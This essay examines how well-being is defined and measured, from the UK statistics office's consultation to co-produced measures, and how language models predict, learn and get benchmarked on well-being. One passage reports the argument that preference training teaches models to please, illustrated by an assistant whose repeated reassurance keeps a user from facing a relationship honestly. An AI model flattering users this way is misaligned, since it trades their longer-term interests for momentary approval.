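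The final measure combined subjective indicators, such as happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, with objective ones, such as life expectancy and educational achievement. It had 41 headline indicators, a number the office later reduced. Alexandrova says the office settled the dispute between experts partly by including as many items as was practical. She thinks the measure has problems, but that its value assumptions have "arguably" passed the kind of test she has in mind.

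This seems generous, because the respondents chose to take part and so may not have resembled the public, and they commented on a list without having to persuade each other. The office also made some important choices before the consultation ended. In April 2011, it began asking people in a survey of 200,000 adults a year how satisfied they were with their lives, how happy and how anxious they had felt the day before, and how worthwhile the things they did seemed. Two groups of academics had given the office conflicting advice about which questions to ask. The public could still object that these questions were not enough, and the final measure does cover much more than feelings and satisfaction.

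A set of 41 indicators also doesn't settle how much weight each one should get. If life satisfaction rises and educational achievement falls, a minister can emphasise whichever figure suits her. Benjamin and colleagues observe that people want summary figures, so users often apply their own weights. The consultation made the measure broader and gave the public a chance to object, but it left the choice of weights to whoever uses the figures.

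### Designing measures together

Alexandrova has since argued for involving people earlier, before there is a list for them to comment on. In a 2022 paper, *Democratising Measurement*, she and the social scientist Mark Fabian discuss how researchers should handle thick concepts like well-being. They think that, especially in public policy, the responsible course is to make the value judgment through a legitimate political process that includes everyone with a stake in the research. They call this co-production. The alternatives they consider are for researchers to treat "well-being" as a technical term, as Nagel's followers recommend, or to make the value judgment themselves.

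They tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, working with people who had experienced sudden financial hardship to develop a concept of thriving for people in that situation. In 3:16's *On the Science of Wellbeing*, an interview from that period, Alexandrova says that listening to these people and learning from them was central to the exercise. She argues that researchers who want to understand people's experience should talk to them on equal terms and be ready to change their concepts. She had once hoped that philosophers could repair well-being science by giving it the right theory, but she now thinks they can at most offer a library of concepts and explain the advantages and disadvantages of each.

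Co-production can reveal things that a general scale misses. Someone who has just lost her income might say that thriving includes being able to open a letter without dread, which no item on Diener's scale covers. Alexandrova also gives the example of families whose children have special needs. A good measure for them would cover how they cope with the benefits system and prejudice against disabled people, and how they balance the needs of different family members.

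The drawback is that each measure fits only one group. Hersch argues that a minister of education or health may not need a general account of well-being, but a prime minister who divides a budget between education, health and defence does, at least if she cares about how her decisions affect people's lives. Suppose she has to choose between a fund for people in sudden hardship and better care for the dying. Two co-produced measures could show how much each programme helps by the standards of its own beneficiaries, but she could not use them to work out which programme does more good. Alexandrova doubts that anyone can measure general well-being at all, so she would probably say that no measure can support this comparison, but the prime minister would still have to make it.

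### Moral judgment in the everyday concept

People who help choose a standard of well-being may not separate it from their moral views. Prinzing cited experiments by Jonathan Phillips and his colleagues to show that the everyday concept of happiness is evaluative. Their 2017 paper, *True Happiness*, reports five studies of why people judge a character with plenty of good feeling, little bad feeling and high life satisfaction to be less happy if he lives immorally. Academics, including those who study happiness, made the same judgment.

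Phillips and his colleagues then tested three other explanations. Participants might have been reluctant to say anything good about a bad person, believed that in a just world wrongdoers don't end up happy, or assumed that the wrongdoer secretly felt worse than the story claimed. The evidence went against all three. In the last study, the researchers compared moral value with other kinds of value and concluded that only moral value is part of what people ordinarily mean by happiness.

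These experiments were about happiness, not well-being, and participants judged other people in short stories, so they may judge their own lives differently. But the respondents to Benjamin and colleagues' survey also gave high weights to morality, both their own and other people's, so the pattern is not limited to stories about immoral people.

If a public deliberation adopts a measure that counts dishonest people as doing less well, researchers who use it will find that dishonest people have lower well-being because of how the measure defines well-being. Alexandrova's Aristotelian finds little well-being among sociopaths for the same reason. A reader who didn't know this could take the result as scientific evidence in favour of honesty, when it only restates the kind of moral opinion that well-being science was meant to replace.

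Researchers could ask participants to leave morality out and consider only what is good for the person herself. But Alexandrova says in the Hear This Idea interview that many people outside modern academic philosophy would not recognise this separation, and that for Aristotle acting well was a large part of living well. If researchers insist on the separation, they impose a philosophical view of well-being on people who were invited to choose their own, but if they don't, some of what they measure is moral approval. They can at least report which items participants included on moral grounds, so that readers can recalculate the results without those items.

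Moral opinion formed through deliberation is still better than the kind Railton distrusted, which neglects people with little power. Alexandrova's rule would have required including enslaved people in any discussion of a measure that affected them, and they could have described harms that respectable people in a slaveholding society ignored. But they might have been outvoted or too frightened to speak, and somebody would have had to insist on inviting them.

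When such a process works, the people affected have a reason to accept the measure, it is more likely to fit their lives, and outsiders can see who chose it and why. The measure still rests on opinions about what is good for people, but those opinions come from more people, who have had to answer objections to them.

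## What do AI systems take from well-being research?

AI systems already draw on well-being research, mostly without public deliberation about the measures. Language models learn from text that includes this research and other writing about good and bad lives. They also learn which lives people prefer. Researchers score models on psychologists' lists of goods, and some now propose training models to improve their users' well-being.

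In each case, a value judgment can enter through the construct, the items used to measure it, the weights on those items, or the grader. The grader matters more for AI systems than for questionnaires, where respondents judge their own lives, because a third party usually decides whether a model's advice was good for the person who received it.

### Learning from text

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, tested what four language models had learned about well-being from their training text. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples between 2017 and 2022. They turned each person's answers into a short description that included age, education, health, income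 and sense of freedom. Each model predicted how satisfied that person was with life, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared the prediction with the person's own answer.

The construct is life satisfaction, so a model could do well only by predicting how people judge their own lives. Its score would not reflect whether it could predict who is cheerful or who has real opportunities.

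GPT-4o mini and Llama's predictions of people's satisfaction were off by 1.57 points on average, and those of Gemma, the least accurate, by 1.80. A simple linear regression was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the satisfaction answers of 80% of the sample and tested it on the rest, while the language models were given none of those answers. The models still got the broad pattern right, predicting that richer, healthier and freer people are more satisfied.

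The models' mistakes are better evidence of what they had learned. Three of the four predicted that satisfaction rises strongly with education. In the survey, education makes little difference among people with similar incomes, jobs and marital status. Well-being researchers have known this for years, so a model trained mainly on their papers should have predicted it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the public habit of treating education as a mark of success. If so, the models learned partly from ordinary opinion about good lives, and research was too small a share of the text to correct it. The models also exaggerated the harm of unemployment and poor health, and gave too little weight to income and freedom.

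The models understated the differences between countries. Among people in similar circumstances, countries' average satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models' predictions mostly stayed within half a point of the United States, and Llama's within 0.2, even though every description named the country. The models missed most of the dissatisfaction in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe, and the unusually high satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru.

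Errors tended to be larger in countries with lower incomes, lower scores on the Human Development Index and fewer internet users. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking and well-connected places. In support of this explanation, the models predicted nearly the same relationship between income and satisfaction everywhere, although income makes a bigger difference in poorer countries. Part of the gap may arise simply because people's answers vary more in poorer countries, as earlier research finds, which makes them harder for anyone to predict.

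The team also ran a preregistered experiment to test how models use research they are given. They had another AI model write fake papers claiming, for example, that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with life and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. They put the papers in the prompt and added one such feature to the description of each survey respondent. They also tested a gradual series of five features between these two that no paper mentioned, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping a dragon as a pet.

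The predictions of GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually along this series. When the fake papers reported the opposite effect, the predictions reversed, and papers on unrelated topics produced no such pattern. Claude's predictions moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from no effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording and lack conceptual understanding. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a careful person who believed that unicorn voices make people happy might also expect messages from mythical beings to help. It shows more clearly that three of the models' predictions followed the fake papers, whether the papers reported an invented effect or its reverse.

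The researchers then tried to use this readiness to correct a real error. Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe were about as satisfied as Americans in similar circumstances, or more so. The researchers told it that people in sub-Saharan Africa are, on average, less satisfied with their lives than people in most of the rest of the world. Its predictions for all four countries fell below those for the United States, and its errors there shrank substantially, though a gap remained. But the sentence they gave Claude revealed the direction of the error. A harder test would have used a finding that doesn't mention averages, such as the weak link between health and satisfaction among Oshiwambo speakers. The sentence also changed Claude's predictions for Latin America and other regions it did not mention. *Simulating human well-being with large language models*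 (2025), the published version of the study, warns against using language models as substitutes for people's own reports.

### Newer models

One member of the team, Powdthavee (2026), has since tested newer models on the same survey. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* covers 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It examines both average satisfaction and how much satisfaction varies among people with similar incomes.

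The models predicted averages fairly well. Each step up a ten-step income scale went with 0.22 more points of satisfaction in the survey and 0.24 to 0.28 more in the predictions. But their predictions varied too little from person to person. Within an income group, the standard deviation of people's answers, a measure of spread, averaged 2.17, compared with 1.64 for Gemini's predictions and 0.86 to 1.02 for those of the other five models.

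Some of this shrinkage would occur even with a perfect forecaster. A short description leaves out most of what makes someone satisfied, so the best guess about people with similar descriptions is close to their average, and the guesses vary less than the real answers. The shrinkage causes trouble when someone treats the predictions as survey answers. A government that used them to find its least satisfied citizens would probably find too few.

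Powdthavee's main finding is that the models shrank the variation but largely kept its pattern. In the survey, satisfaction varies most among people with low incomes. To compare patterns, he divided the spread in each income group *j* by the average spread across all ten groups, using the share of people in each group, *w*ₖ, as weights:

*D*ⱼ = *SD*ⱼ / Σₖ *w*ₖ *SD*ₖ

The poorest group scored about 1.45 in the survey, meaning its answers varied 45% more than average, and 1.58 in Claude Sonnet 5's predictions. The seventh group scored 0.85 in the survey and 0.83 in Claude's predictions. The match was worse for the top group, which scored about 1 in the survey and 1.22 in Claude's predictions. Statistical tests ruled out an exact match for all six models.

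Powdthavee then removed income from the descriptions of 2,000 people, and the pattern in Claude's predictions hardly changed. Claude seems to have inferred the pattern from other details of people's lives, such as their education, work and material hardship, rather than applied a rule about income that it had read in a paper. These comparisons are between income groups, so they don't show whether newer models make smaller errors in Ethiopia than the older ones did.

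Researchers can also train a model directly on survey answers instead of general text. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) reports doing this with a government survey of 19,000 people in Denmark. The best system classified people's satisfaction correctly 93.8% of the time. But its macro F1 score, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, was only 73%, so it probably did much worse on the smaller group, which would be the dissatisfied in a country where most people are satisfied.

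### Learning what people prefer

Economists use people's choices to avoid deciding for them what is good. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, 2026) tested whether a language model chooses between lives as people do. They used 28 life stories of three to five paragraphs, each covering a person's work, family, friendships, income and death. They varied some details at random, including income, age at death (from 60 to 90) and whether the story mentioned hardship at work. They showed people pairs of stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?"

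About 2,900 Americans made nearly 30,000 of these choices, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the US adult population. They gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before publishing the human results, so the model could not have learned those results from its training text.

Two people who saw the same pair of lives chose the same one 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a given person about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. So the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

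This is less surprising because people are inconsistent. Those who saw the same pair of lives again four weeks later made the same choice only 74% of the time, while GPT-5.4 repeated its choices much more often. Using a statistical model to separate inconsistency from real disagreement, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average pair, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. GPT-5.4 picked the majority's favourite in about 86% of pairs, or 92% when it reasoned first. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so the data can't rule out that it picked the majority's favourite in every pair.

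The researchers also compared how much GPT-5.4 and people valued a longer life, or a job without hardship, relative to income. Without reasoning, the model valued longevity about 45% more highly than people did and the absence of hardship about 30% less, but neither difference was statistically significant. With reasoning, it valued longevity more than twice as highly as people did, a significant difference. Reasoning made the model better at predicting people's choices but worse at matching the weights behind them. Without reasoning, the order of the stories also affected the model's choices five times as much as people's, and in the opposite direction, so its choices did not reflect only preferences about lives.

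The construct in this study is preference satisfaction. The items are stories that a research assistant wrote and the researchers edited, and nobody in them dies before 60. The weights come from American adults. The largest problem is that a system that follows the majority would be wrong about the 20% who prefer the other life. Abdel Haq and colleagues tried giving the model each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children, and then their attitudes to matters such as money, work and risk, but neither meaningfully improved its match with people's preferences. They also say they can't yet be certain whether the model recovers those preferences or reproduces people's biases.

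### Preferences in alignment research

Preferences have a much larger role in how developers train models. In the usual method, people compare two responses and say which is better, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. Researchers often call this aligning AI with human values. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines what "values" means in 94 papers. The review started from four influential papers, collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, ranked these by citations and kept those centrally concerned with values.

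Of the papers, 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. About 87% trained models by maximising a utility function, a single number that represents how good an outcome is, and 91% did not specify whose values they meant. Only 9% treated principles, such as human rights, as the basis of values.

These figures probably overstate how much the field relies on preferences. The four starting papers are all about training models on human feedback or preferences, so many of the papers that cite them were bound to be too. The readers also disagreed often. Pairs of readers gave the same answer about 86% of the time on whether a paper used preferences or principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defined value at all, and 54% on whether it assumed one basic value or several. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen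 figures in their table average about 70%. The gap is perhaps because the readers settled some disagreements afterwards.

Even so, the figures on preferences fit how the methods work, because a system that learns from comparisons needs no definition of a good life. Anyone who uses such a system as a life adviser relies on the economists' assumption that what people choose is good for them, even if the developers never discussed it, and Alexandrova would call this inattention.

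### Scoring models on flourishing

Some researchers use well-being science to test models. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which tests how well a model's answers support people's flourishing. Most of the team work at the companies Gloo and Valkyrie Intelligence. Unlike the papers in the alignment review, this one sets out a view of what is good for people.

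Six of the seven domains in Hilliard and colleagues' benchmark come from the longer version of VanderWeele's Harvard measure, and the team added the seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele treats religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not a component of it. Hilliard and colleagues justify the addition partly with research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, showing that people in active church communities tend to flourish more in other respects. This supports VanderWeele's position better than theirs, because if faith makes people happier and healthier, the other domains already count the benefit. The team also argues that many religious people see communion with God as central to a good life. This is a reason to count faith as part of those people's well-being, but the benchmark gives faith the same weight as health for everyone.

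The benchmark has 1,229 questions, and about seven in ten have a fixed right answer. The researchers took many of these from professional exams and existing AI tests, and they say the mix mainly reflects what was readily available. The fixed-answer questions about character come from a set of moral scenarios, in which a model has to say which acts are clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Part of its score for supporting human flourishing therefore depends on agreeing with American moral opinion, which learning from well-being science was supposed to avoid.

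The remaining questions are open-ended, such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" Other language models grade the answers, acting as an expert in each domain, such as a financial professional. The grader decides whether an answer is relevant to its domain and then answers yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether the advice is actionable. An answer can count towards several domains, so if a reply about retirement savings recommends talking to one's family, the relationships grader scores it too.

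Each domain then has three scores, one for questions with a right answer, one for its own open questions, and one for relevant answers to other domains' questions. The benchmark combines them with geometric means, like the Human Development Index:

Domain score = (right answers × own open questions × other domains' questions)^(1/3)

Overall score = (product of the seven domain scores)^(1/7)

A geometric mean punishes a low score in any one area. Hilliard and colleagues chose it so that a model could not make up for bad advice about relationships with excellent advice about money. OpenAI's o3 did best of the 28 models they tested, with 72 out of 100:

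| Domain | Right answers | Own open questions | Other domains' questions | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 80 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| Relationships | 69 | 89 | 79 | 79 |
| Happiness | 89 | 56 | 63 | 68 |
| Meaning | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| Health | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Finances | 94 | 89 | 80 | 88 |
| Faith | 74 | 43 | 25 | 43 |

o3's geometric mean across the six domains other than faith is about 78. It would still come first without faith, because every model did badly on faith, but its gap to the team's target of 90 would shrink by a third. The team concluded that no model was acceptably aligned with human flourishing, especially on faith, character and meaning. That conclusion depends on the target, which they call somewhat arbitrary, and the verdict on faith also depends on their decision to include it.

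The choice of grader is the weakest part of the design. One of the graders, GPT-4o mini, had the lowest character score of all 28 models when it took the test itself. It got only 6% of the moral scenarios right, while guessing between the four options would give about 25%. It either misunderstood the format or regularly disagreed with the answer key, and either is a reason to doubt it as a judge of character. The researchers planned to compare the graders with human experts, but had not done so when they published. They also acknowledge that they measured the quality of advice, and that it would take a long-term study to find out whether people flourish after following it.

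### Training models for well-being

A developer could also train a model directly on people's well-being. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for something like this because they think training on immediate preferences teaches models to please. Such training works when someone wants a summary or a piece of code, but works badly when someone asks about a relationship, because what they want to hear may not help them. The paper cites research showing that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that their well-being does not improve as a result.

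They propose that AI companies offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term well-being. Users would also choose a role for the system: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. To check whether the mode works, they suggest contacting willing users days or weeks later. They recommend PERMA and the Satisfaction With Life Scale for whole studies, along with outcomes specific to the decision, such as regret.

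For training, they describe three kinds of signal:

- The cheapest is to grade single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone live with uncertainty.
- A more expensive option is to train a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their results, for example by which one left the user with less regret.

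They illustrate the need for such signals with a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. Each comforting reply seems harmless, but after weeks of them the user has put off looking honestly at the situation.

Anderson and colleagues point out that someone has to specify the goal before using these techniques. They define well-being broadly, as a person's longer-term functioning and life outcomes, and say this doesn't require committing to one philosophical doctrine. But the two questionnaires they recommend can give conflicting results. The contented hermit would score well on the satisfaction scale and badly on the relationship questions in PERMA. Developers who judged coaches by PERMA would favour one that pushed him towards other people, while developers who used the satisfaction scale might favour one that left him alone.

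Satisfaction is also a risky target because a system could raise a user's score by persuading her to expect less of life, much as the government does when it offers therapy to a tenant in a damp flat. Anderson and colleagues reduce this risk by proposing the questionnaires for evaluating studies, not as training rewards. They would, however, allow follow-up measures to become training signals once researchers had validated them.

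Anderson and colleagues take seriously the objection that a well-being mode would impose values on people. They answer that users would choose the mode, see the reasons when it disagreed with them and be free to overrule it, though they admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Although users would choose how much the system pushes them, the provider would still decide what it pushes them towards. Anderson and colleagues do ask providers to disclose what each mode optimises for, so users could at least see that choice.

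Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want users to make more of this choice themselves. Their paper, *Positive Alignment*, is a research agenda, not a statement of company policy, though the group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They compare alignment research to psychology before positive psychology, when the field focused on illness. They think AI researchers have focused on preventing harm, and that a system can be safe without doing people much good. They propose that developers also build systems that actively support human flourishing, which they describe by drawing on VanderWeele's domains.

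They recognise that this could become paternalistic. A system with hidden assumptions about the good life could push people towards a narrow set of values in the name of benevolence. So they want flourishing to be "user-authored", with individuals and communities deciding which goals a system should pursue for them. One person might want it only to follow instructions, while another might let it hold her to her long-term aims.

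This resembles Haybron and Tiberius's proposal for governments, and the widow near Calcutta is a problem for both. She might form a very modest idea of flourishing, and the system would help her achieve it. Laukkonen and colleagues do not think a system should satisfy preferences regardless of whether they are appropriate, so they would probably want it to do more for her. But then someone else has to decide that her preferences are inappropriate.

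## Does an AI that learns from this science only inherit its researchers' judgments?

An AI that judged a user's wishes too modest would be applying some standard of what is good for her. If it had learned that standard from well-being research, a critic could say it was only repeating the researchers' opinions. Alexandrova points out that researchers who adopt their field's usual questionnaire also adopt a value judgment, which supports this objection. She writes about scientists, but it is reasonable to extend her point to an AI that learns from thousands of papers using Diener's scale, since it is in a similar position.

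The objection can mean three things:

1. The system starts from the researchers' judgments about what is good for people.
2. The system cannot revise those judgments.
3. The judgments are moral ones.

Together, these claims would mean that the proposal replaces the public's moral opinions with those of a few thousand psychologists and economists. But the claims are independent of each other. For example, most children start from their parents' values, and many have rejected some of those values by the age of twenty.

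### Where the system starts

Alexandrova says that a definition of well-being limits what researchers can find, just as a theory limits what they can observe. Training can pass this limit on to an AI. Suppose a developer trains a system to predict people's scores on Diener's scale and labels its output "well-being". More data will improve the predictions, but the system will never learn that a satisfied person can be badly off, because its data contain no such example.

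An AI may also miss things the researchers knew. Besser quotes Alexandrova's view that scientists use philosophical theories of well-being as models, tools that help them build a measure but only work with outside knowledge. For example, a psychologist who designs a questionnaire for people recovering from strokes knows why she left out questions about ambition, but an AI trained only on the scores might use them to advise a teenager without that information.

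A system that learned from the whole field would find conflicting judgments, because researchers disagree about what well-being is. It could learn what follows from each conception without endorsing any of them. Language models also learn from much besides research. Three of the four that Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested overrated education, probably because the public does, so such systems do not inherit only the researchers' judgments.

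But a system that gives advice has to go beyond conditional claims and rely on some view of what is good for people, possibly a mixture that no researcher would defend. It therefore starts from other people's value judgments, including some from well-being research. Whether this is a serious objection depends on what the system, or anyone else, can do about those judgments.

### The comparison with health

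Harris replies that health is also hard to define, yet nobody thinks medicine is just doctors' opinions. An AI that learned from medical research that smoking causes lung cancer would know something true, however its makers defined health.

The usual answer is that health is value-laden too. The World Health Organization defined it in 1946 as "a state of complete physical, mental and social wellbeing". If that is right, health can't be an independent model for well-being, because defining health requires defining well-being first. Alexandrova adds that researchers justify measures of health partly by how well they capture well-being. The philosopher Christopher Boorse has tried to keep values out by defining health as the normal functioning of the body's parts for a person's species, age and sex. On his account, doctors could establish that a woman is infertile and therefore not fully healthy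 without making a value judgment. But if she doesn't want children, her infertility would not show that she is worse off.

But the answer also helps Harris. If health is value-laden and medicine still makes discoveries, then being value-laden doesn't prevent discovery. The philosopher Richard Boyd (1988) explains how this is possible in *How to Be a Moral Realist*. He treats "healthy" as a term for a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because they support each other or have common underlying causes. No fixed list of necessary conditions defines the term. Medical research can show which properties belong in the cluster and can settle some doubtful cases, sometimes against people's first impressions. Other cases stay vague, and Boyd thinks only an artificial definition could remove the vagueness.

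People with high blood pressure often feel well, but doctors learned that it leads to strokes and now treat it as a health problem. They could revise their view because everyone already agreed that strokes are bad. Medical research is less help when the disagreement is about the outcomes themselves. A surgeon can learn from trials how likely an operation is to give an old man two more years and how likely it is to leave him confused, but not whether the two years are worth the risk to him. The comparison with health therefore helps when everyone agrees that a consequence is bad, but it doesn't help with the choice between satisfaction and good feeling.

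### What the thermometer had that well-being lacks

A more general reply is that every science starts from assumptions it can't check in advance. Boyd argues that scientists depend on their current theories when they design experiments, choose problems, build instruments and assess evidence, so every test relies on assumptions. He thinks this dependence is why science works. If the current theories are roughly true, they lead to reliable instruments, and the new findings from those instruments improve the theories and then the instruments. It would then be normal for an AI to start from its researchers' assumptions, provided something can correct them.

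The history of thermometers, which Hersch uses as a model for well-being research, shows how this correction can work. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes how investigators tried to find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc mixed measured amounts of hot and cold water, calculated the temperature the mixture should have, and found that a mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer they already trusted.

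In the 1840s, the French physicist Victor Regnault tested thermometers with fewer assumptions, requiring only that those of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures because their readings depended on the kind of glass. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different pressures, so he preferred them, without claiming to know the true temperature. Later, William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to any particular substance, which let physicists correct the air thermometer.

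Psychologists use a version of Regnault's test when they check whether a scale gives consistent results. These checks have exposed some bad items, such as the one about living one's life over, which did not work in Namibia. But Diener's scale passes reasonably well overall, and good measures of feeling pass too, so we can't use the test to choose between them.

Kelvin's kind of progress in measuring temperature is harder to copy for well-being. A psychologist could prefer whichever measure fits best into a theory that predicts how people behave, how long they live and whether they keep their jobs. But a measure of ambition might predict careers better than any measure of well-being without showing that ambition is good for people. Temperature only had to help explain physical events, but well-being also has to be worth having, so the evidence used to correct a measure of it must include evidence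 about value.

### Feelings as evidence about value

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2004), in *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, argues that such evidence exists and that people use it all the time. The evidence is emotional experience, by which she means feelings *about* something, such as joy at seeing a friend or misery during a long ordeal. Her example is Diane, who goes into politics expecting to enjoy the challenge and the power. Instead, the backbiting depresses her, raising money makes her feel compromised, and even her victories feel hollow. Diane concludes that politics isn't worthwhile for her.

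Anderson gives three reasons why Diane's feelings can count as evidence. First, the feelings represent political life as being a certain way. Second, they came as an unwelcome surprise, so they do not just repeat what Diane already wanted and believed. Third, they can be mistaken. Diane's ally Sharon might point out that a victory that seemed merely symbolic had changed the terms of the debate, and if Sharon is right, Diane has less reason to be disappointed. Anderson compares emotions to perceptions, which can also persist after we know they mislead us. Diane would be a dogmatist if she ignored years of misery because she had decided in advance that politics was right for her.

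This is similar to Railton's account of how Lonnie learns to want clear drinks, and it is the best candidate for the role of Regnault's air thermometer. But people can interpret feelings to fit the theory they already hold. In *Value-Added Science*, Alexandrova recalls that when psychologists equated well-being with pleasant experience, critics pointed out that people also seem to care about meaning, autonomy and achievement. Some of the psychologists replied that these were just biases. No evidence can correct a researcher who treats every sign that he is wrong as a bias.

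Feelings can also mislead for the same reasons that satisfaction scores did in the case of the widow near Calcutta. Anderson would discount a feeling that rests on error, confusion or too narrow a view. If the widow is content because nobody has told her that her illness is treatable, we can tell her and see whether she still feels the same. But suppose she knows everything relevant and is still content to eat last. Anderson's approach would seem to count her contentment as evidence that her life is going well, while Sen would say that she has learned to want too little, and collecting more of her feelings would not settle the disagreement.

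### What the divorce researchers learned

Anderson tests her view on *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. The researchers were feminists, but they began without a settled view of divorce, since it might free women from oppressive marriages or let men abandon their wives.

Earlier researchers often compared families with and without divorce and looked for harm. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, because marriages that end in divorce were already in trouble. The clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who worked with people struggling to cope, saw divorce as trauma and loss. Stewart's team allowed that it might also be an opportunity for personal growth. They found families through court records instead of clinics, followed them over time, and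 asked them how they felt about the changes in their lives.

They did find growth. Seventy per cent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Many had less money than before, as other researchers had found, but were pleased with their finances because they now controlled what they had. Researchers who looked only at income would have missed this.

Anderson's general test is that value judgments must not drive research to a conclusion fixed in advance. This is her answer to a critic who says that feminists found what they wanted to find. Expecting that divorce *might* lead to growth doesn't guarantee that the data will show any. She thinks Wallerstein's mistake was drawing her cases from people in difficulty, not using a value-laden idea of loss.

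Stewart's team also reported results they disliked. Regular visits from fathers who had moved out seemed to harm some children. The team looked further and found that the harm came when the parents were still fighting, probably because each visit meant another argument. They then decided it would be unfair to examine only unwelcome results this closely, so they rechecked one they had liked, that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. This was true only of mothers who had worked before the divorce. Those who had stayed at home did worse if they went out to work afterwards.

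This is a good example of facts changing value judgments, but most of the judgments that changed were about whether a particular thing, such as a job or a father's visit, is good for a certain kind of person. The standards for doing well or badly stayed the same. The team counted illness, poor sleep, money trouble and people's own assessments, and Anderson says there is little dispute about most of the objective measures. She defends using self-assessments by arguing that people have special, though not infallible, authority about their own well-being. That claim seems right to many people, but the divorce data could not have shown it to be wrong.

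The team came closest to changing a more basic value when they studied parental authority. Supporters of the traditional family value firm authority over children as part of what a family should be, not only for its effects. After divorcing, some mothers found that firm authority no longer made sense and began to consult their children more. These mothers did better, and their children did no worse. Anderson takes the mothers' experience as evidence that firm authority was not valuable in itself for people in their situation. A traditionalist could reply that the mothers had merely adapted to a second-best situation. This reply is not necessarily dogmatic, but to defend it he would have to say what experience would change his mind.

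### What orphanages showed

Alexandrova says that reading Anderson led her to see that some scientific knowledge is about values. Her own example is how psychologists learned that orphanages harm children. She thinks facts and values develop together in such research. To notice the harm, psychologists need some idea of what is good for children, and what they notice then improves that idea.

An early case shows why the correction worked. In the 1940s, the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a clean, well-equipped foundling home, where each nurse looked after many of them, with babies in a prison nursery whose own mothers cared for them. The babies in the foundling home fell far behind, and many died. People who thought babies need only food, hygiene and medical care had to reconsider, because illness and death counted as failures by their standard too. Psychologists could then conclude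 that affection matters without first persuading these people that it is good in itself.

Researchers can revise many of their judgments about what is good for people, but mainly when the evidence counts against those judgments by a standard they already accept. Disputes over how to measure well-being are different. When a hedonist and a life-satisfaction theorist disagree about the tortured artist, neither has to accept that his standard has failed.

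### Boyd's case for moral progress

Boyd is more optimistic. He thinks that moral inquiry can improve in the same way as physics and chemistry. On his account, people have physical needs, and probably also needs for love and friendship, cooperation, control over their own lives, art and intellectual life, and recreation. He thinks the things that satisfy these needs tend to support each other when enjoyed in moderation, much like the properties that make up health. For example, a person with good friends may recover from illness faster, and good health makes it easier to keep friends. Social conditions such as mutual respect, democracy and access to education also help to hold these goods together. Boyd considers an action or policy morally good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the conditions that sustain them.

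If he is right, observation has the same role in ethics as in any study of human beings, and societies carry out something like experiments. He argues that people could not understand the role of democracy in human life, or see fully how wrong slavery was, until there were some limited democracies to learn from.

One objection is that this method improves beliefs only if they start out roughly true. If people began with badly mistaken ideas about what is good, adjusting their beliefs to fit each other would make them more consistent but still mistaken. Boyd accepts this condition and claims only to show that moral realism is plausible, but he argues that the condition is not very demanding. Chemists in the seventeenth century were wrong about almost everything except that the properties of substances depend on stable particles, and this was enough to get them started. Biologists before Darwin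 believed that God had designed every animal, but still learned a great deal about anatomy.

Boyd also thinks that our starting point in ethics depended less on luck than our starting point in chemistry did, because evolution gives us good reason to expect that people can recognise many of their own needs and those of others. This is convincing for hunger, pain and loneliness. But natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors to leave descendants, which may include a craving for status that people can never satisfy. It also gives us no particular reason to trust our views on whether satisfaction matters more than pleasure. Boyd's argument is therefore strongest for the basic needs, on which the measures already agree.

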